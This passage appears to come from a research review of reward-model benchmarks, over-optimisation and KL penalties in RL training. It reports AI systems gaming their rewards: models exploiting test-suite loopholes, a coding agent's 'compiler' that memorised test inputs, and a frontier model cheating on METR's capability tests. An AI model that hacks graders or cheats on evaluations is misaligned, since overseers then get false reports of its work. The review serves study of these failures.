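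Calculated from the published scores, the benchmark's correlation with PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 when three deliberately poor ones are excluded. For best-of-16 sampling, the correlations are 0.92 and 0.66. A benchmark can therefore identify very poor reward models and still rank the plausible ones wrongly for reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Five reward models with high benchmark scores did poorly under PPO, and each had either come from a different base model from the policy's or learned from data unlike the PPO prompts. Among the nine good reward models without such a mismatch, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but PPO results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. They reported the best checkpoint across several settings, so these figures compare peaks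 and don't show which reward model would do more damage if training continued past its peak. Malik and colleagues recommend adapting the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own training instead of using the reward model itself.

Other studies have also found that older benchmarks predict training results poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to predict training results because running RLHF for every candidate is too expensive. It reports a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and performance after RLHF. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, using GRPO, a policy-gradient method. Accuracy on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in results, compared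 with more than 60% for the paper's own benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a higher correlation than other benchmarks with results from both best-of-n and PPO. Researchers who introduce a benchmark have an interest in such findings, and a correlation on one set of reward models and policies may not hold for another.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that training with reward models that scored higher on RewardBench didn't necessarily give better results on a chat benchmark, and that the reward models' vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

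Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give a clear example with two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. When Lai and colleagues used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the performance of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

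The reward models differed in how often they chose the right answer for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, this happened in 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A policy can exploit this by adding bullet points to bad answers to raise their scores. But the reasons were judged by another AI model, and comparing only two reward models isn't enough to establish that bad reasons caused the collapse.

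### Scoring reward models by over-optimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation directly for 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, with the correctness of the answer as the true reward. They fitted curves of proxy reward and true reward for best-of-n up to 1,024 samples, or 5.93 nats, and defined

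γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true-reward curve)

A lower γ means the proxy tracks true reward more closely. γ was strongly correlated with best-of-64 results and explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results. But measuring it took over 500,000 model calls per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for tests that would predict it with less computation.

Scores on a test like the mathematics part of RewardBench, which compares human-written solutions with wrong answers from GPT-4, explained only 3% of the variation in γ for one policy. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well on such a test by judging length or style. Scores on the best test, which compared three right and three wrong answers from various models, explained 94%.

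The tests that best predicted γ were not the best predictors of PPO results. One test explained nearly 90% of the variation in γ but only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. With only 14 reward models, this difference could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues advise using γ to check benchmarks, but not treating it as the goal.

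Since γ averages over a range of optimisation strengths, it can also favour a proxy that another has already overtaken. In the fitted curves for best-of-n, proxy H overtakes proxy G in true reward at about 147 samples. If both proxy scores rise by 1 per unit of d, γ measured up to 1,024 samples is 0.68 for G and 0.80 for H, which favours G. But at 1,024 samples, H yields a true reward of 1.06 and G yields 0.95. γ doesn't favour H until the range extends to about 22,000 samples.

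### What limit criteria would have predicted

None of these studies compared benchmark accuracy with a tail test, or any other criterion based on unlimited optimisation, as a predictor of training results. The simplest such criteria would probably have predicted very little about the 17 reward models of Malik and colleagues, whose PPO results range from 38.0 to 60.7. All 17 are presumably hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, so that criterion would not distinguish them. A tail test would not distinguish them either if their errors are all light-tailed, as the errors of the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be.

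Wen and colleagues came closest to testing such a prediction. They worked out what should happen if true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, which is a case where the tail theorems predict that true reward keeps rising. If σ_R and σ are the standard deviations of true reward and error, then

accuracy = 1 − arctan(σ / σ_R) / π

share of proxy gain that is real = σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ²)

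An accuracy of 75% means that σ = σ_R, so half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. At 90% accuracy, the share is about 0.90. Under these assumptions, a more accurate proxy gives more true reward at every finite strength of best-of-n.

The best-of-n results didn't fit this prediction well. With one of the ten reward models as the true reward, true reward barely declined as optimisation increased. With another, it fell for nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first case. Wen and colleagues didn't measure the tails of the errors, so this decline, like the one Gao and colleagues saw, could be due to heavy tails, dependence between error and true reward, or both.

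## Evidence from more capable models and current training practice

A ranking of proxies at one optimisation strength helps a developer only while systems stay near that strength. More capable models can fall outside the measured range, as can models trained for longer or with a weaker penalty on drift.

### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments. They also specified a true reward for each environment, so they could track it while the agents learned from the proxy. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

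| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No |
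| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| Atari game | Penalises shooting | No |
| Blood glucose | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes, without a sudden drop |

When the proxy was average speed, small networks let the self-driving cars merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks blocked the slip road, the same exploit that Laidlaw and colleagues saw. A trend fitted to the smaller networks would not have predicted this, which supports the claim by Maier and colleagues that nobody can tell in advance at what point a proxy will fail.

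The four traffic proxies stand in for the same goals, so in principle we could rank them at each network size. Pan and colleagues plotted each proxy separately and used two road layouts, so their results don't identify a size at which the ranking changes. But true reward dropped suddenly under three of the proxies and not under the fourth, so a ranking based on small networks could easily have changed for larger ones.

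Whether a proxy looks harmless can also depend on how strength is measured. With the Atari proxy that undervalues smooth movement, true reward did not fall as networks grew, but with longer training it rose and then fell. In the traffic simulator, letting the cars choose their acceleration more precisely lowered true reward while proxy reward stayed about the same, so a developer monitoring only the proxy would have missed the drop.

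The glucose result depends on a debatable choice of true reward. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues based the true reward on the cost to a poorer patient. At their prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. A developer who cared only about health would have seen steady improvement as the networks grew.

The proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated in most cases, even where true reward fell. Pairs with a very high correlation showed no harm, and the pair with a negative correlation was among the worst. Correlation therefore predicted harm at the extremes but not reliably in between.

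Pan and colleagues also tested whether they could detect a harmful policy by how much its actions differ from a trusted policy's. One detector scored a harmful policy higher than an acceptable one 89% of the time in one traffic task, but only 45% of the time in the pandemic task, where guessing would achieve 50%. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar weakness in the glucose simulator when they penalised a policy for drifting from a trusted policy's actions.

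### Language models of different sizes

Three studies from 2026 come close to repeating this experiment with language models, and they disagree about the effect of capability.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems. The proxy reward came from an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes, and the true reward came from a complete suite. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the complete suite. After the same amount of training, hacks made up 8% of solutions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% from one with 7 billion and 65% from one with 14 billion. The smallest model hacked least because its ability was limited. In the largest model, the true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12 while the proxy pass rate climbed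 to 0.86.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports a more mixed pattern in simple grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the true reward penalises a short cut, but the proxy omits the penalty when no supervisor is present. Two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with a proxy reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10. A 14-billion-parameter model scored higher on both, with a proxy reward of about 40 and a true reward of about 25, although its training stopped before it had converged. The paper describes the gap as narrower for the larger model, but these rounded figures give a gap of 15 for both.

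In a boat-racing puzzle, models of both sizes earned a proxy reward of about 22 by moving back and forth over one tile. Their true reward was near 0 regardless of size, whereas completing laps would have earned about 50.

In Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, the trend runs the other way from Pan and colleagues' result.

In one study, coding agents were given 30 large programming tasks. A visible test suite served as the proxy, and a hidden suite tested the same features in combination. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with higher general ability passed more of the hidden ones. Because the visible scores were so high, the gap between the two scores is close to the share of hidden tests that a program failed. The gap therefore includes ordinary bugs as well as deliberate exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had merely memorised the test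 inputs.

More ability helped in that experiment, but longer tasks and more searching often didn't. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Extra rounds of revision did not close the gap and widened it in several settings. The ranking of search methods also varied between agents. A branching search called AIDE gave the agent Codex its best hidden-test scores, but gave another agent, OpenCode, its largest gap.

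These results are compatible, because a more capable model may be better at identifying both the purpose of the tests and their flaws. Pan and colleagues' agents learned almost everything from the proxy, whereas a language model has already learned a good deal about what a working program should do.

### Several graders from one checkpoint

Beigi and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that compare proxies directly. At about step 180, when hacks made up 40% of solutions, they copied the 14-billion-parameter model and continued training the copies with different graders. Three of these graders each had two of the three known loopholes closed. After 60 more steps, hacks through the remaining loophole made up 61%, 54% or 49% of solutions, depending on the loophole. With all three open, the share of hacks levelled off at about 65%. Closing two loopholes therefore made a grader only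 slightly safer at this strength of optimisation.

Training on the complete test suite cut hacking from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. But when the experimenters switched a copy back to the original grader after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with the 164 steps the original model had taken to reach that level. A grader's danger point, measured in training steps, can therefore come much sooner for a model that has already learned to exploit it. A ranking of graders measured on a fresh model may not hold for such a model.

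There may be some warning before sustained hacking begins. At each checkpoint, the experimenters showed the model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each one was correct, whether a limited grader would accept it, and why. The share of hacks for which the model clearly addressed all three questions passed 35% about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Among checkpoints with less than 5% hacking, those with high scores on these questions averaged 37% hacking 20 steps later. However, the experimenters chose the 35% threshold after seeing the results and had planted the loopholes themselves, so this falls short of a general method for finding a breaking point.

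### Whether developers still penalise drift

People who argue that real systems stay near their reference policy often assume that these systems are trained with a KL penalty. That assumption is only partly right for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

GRPO, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, includes a KL penalty towards the base model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty, arguing that it is unnecessary because a model can move far from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long outputs, also drops it.

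Like PPO, *DAPO* limits how far each update can move the model from a recent version of itself. It stops rewarding relative increases in a token's probability beyond about 28% per round. Over 20 rounds, a token's probability could still rise from 0.5% to about 70%, so limiting each step does little to limit total drift.

Besides removing the penalty, the recipe replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, because learned reward models are prone to hacking. A learned reward model that works well under a tight penalty might be a poor choice without one, so developers need to choose the proxy and the penalty together.

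Other developers keep a penalty but move the reference policy. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in a series of runs with a very small penalty weight, β = 0.0001. They repeatedly reset the reference policy to a recent version of the model because the penalty had begun to dominate training and hold back further gains. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates the reference policy at regular intervals to prevent any single large drift.

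*ARMOR* (2026) uses the best model found so far as the reference, in the phase of training where over-optimisation appears. Even then, the usual KL penalty did not make training both stable and improving. The penalty discourages outputs that the reference policy rarely produces, but it does little to preserve good ones. For example, a model that used two methods of solving a problem equally often can abandon one of them with a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats.

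It is unclear how far models drift when trained without the penalty. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that removing it made little difference to a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, and infers that the model had not moved far. But two models can be equally accurate and still write very different answers. The evidence here also comes from published recipes, mostly for small or medium-sized models. *DAPO* notes that developers of leading reasoning models have kept key training details secret.

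### Graders that only accept or reject

Replacing learned scores with pass-or-fail checks affects the result of unlimited optimisation. Suppose a grader gives 1 to accepted answers and 0 to the rest. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. As the penalty weakens, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to accepted answers, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calls the filtered model.

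For example, suppose that the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time and gets a wrong answer past the grader once in 1,000 tries. If the grader accepts every right answer, then in the limit

share of right answers = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.001) = 99.5%

On a harder problem, which the reference policy solves once in 10,000 tries, only 9% of accepted answers are right. This is still far better than the 0.01% without optimisation. In this idealised case, how graders rank under unlimited optimisation depends on the share of accepted answers that are right. A developer could estimate this share by checking ordinary accepted answers, without finding the highest-scoring text a model could write.

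Without any penalty, every mixture of accepted answers earns the same proxy reward, even if all the answers in it are wrong, so the limit no longer determines how much true reward the grader yields.

Actual training can also differ from idealised optimisation. In Beigi and colleagues' main run, the true pass rate fell sharply even though correct answers would also have passed the proxy. Their grader gave partial credit, so the run did not test a purely accept-or-reject proxy. A single loophole that works on every problem may also be easier for a network to learn than thousands of different solutions.

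### Many short stages

Resetting the reference policy can turn a series of modest shifts into a very large one. Suppose that outputs vary along one dimension and follow a normal distribution, and that training moves the mean without changing the standard deviation σ. The divergence is then

KL = (shift in mean)² / (2σ²)

so a stage of K nats moves the mean by σ√(2K). After r stages in the same direction, the mean has moved r times as far, and the divergence from the original model is

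(r × σ√(2K))² / (2σ²) = r²K

Five stages of 10 nats each in the same direction therefore end 250 nats from the start. The total would be 50 if each stage moved at right angles to all the others, and smaller if later stages undid earlier ones.

If the proxy stays the same, there is good reason to expect the effects of the stages to accumulate. When every stage has weight λ and converges, r stages have the same effect as a single stage with weight rλ. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same result in terms of the penalty weight, where the optimal policy at stage i is the one for a fixed reference and a penalty of β/i. Adding stages therefore moves the policy towards unlimited optimisation, even though each stage has a firm penalty.

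Proxies C and D from the four-output example show how this can affect a ranking. With the scores given earlier and λ = 5 in every stage, they yield the following true rewards.

| Stages completed | Equivalent λ | True reward under C | True reward under D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

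C is clearly better for the first four stages but worse after the fifth. During the fifth stage, the policy trained on C moves only 0.018 nats from its latest reference, although it ends 3.29 nats from the original model. A developer who monitored only the current KL term would see almost no drift as the proxies' ranking changed.

Fresh labels could prevent this. Under Gao and colleagues' untested formula, training a new reward model on fresh labels before each of k stages multiplies the KL divergence at the crossover by k². Resetting the reference without new labels lets total drift grow by the same factor in the normal example, but does not move the crossover.

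The r²K formula is an illustration, not a forecast for language models. For instance, with an accept-or-reject grader on the easier problem above, the filtered model is only log(1/0.201), or 1.6 nats, from the reference policy, and further stages under the ideal update would not move it farther. Resets can also help. In the experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, resets worked better than weakening the penalty on the matching schedule. The paper suggests this is because the updated reference keeps the policy close to a region where the reward model is reliable.

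### Cheating on a capability test

Frontier models also exploit scoring outside experiments designed to study it. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent setup.

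| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

All three estimates come from the same attempts, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Undetected cheating would count as success in all three, so even the lowest could be too high. METR also cautions that prompt and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

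METR used the test score as a proxy for ability but did not train the model on it. The result shows that a current model will exploit a flawed score, but it does not show which training rewards made the model likely to do so.

### What the observations can rank

These cases support comparing proxies at finite strength, because they are evidence that harm can appear early enough to measure. Beigi and colleagues detected it within 200 training steps, without a theorem about unlimited optimisation. Hackability would probably not have distinguished between Pan and colleagues' nine proxies, as with the 17 reward models of Malik and colleagues.

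The same cases also support the worry about relying on today's ranking. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely exploited a grader that the 14-billion-parameter model exploited most of the time. Some training recipes have dropped the penalty meant to limit drift, and others repeatedly move the reference point for measuring it. A developer therefore can't assume that future systems will stay within the range already tested.

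Finding a crossover requires true reward and total KL divergence for at least two proxies, starting from the same model, and reports from practice rarely include all of this. Beigi and colleagues compare graders from one checkpoint, but report optimisation strength in training steps rather than KL divergence. *Scaling Up RL* tracks KL divergence alongside validation scores, but it doesn't compare graders, and its KL term restarts from zero at every reset. METR's three estimates come from different ways of scoring a finished model, so they provide no evidence about how training on different rewards would have changed it.
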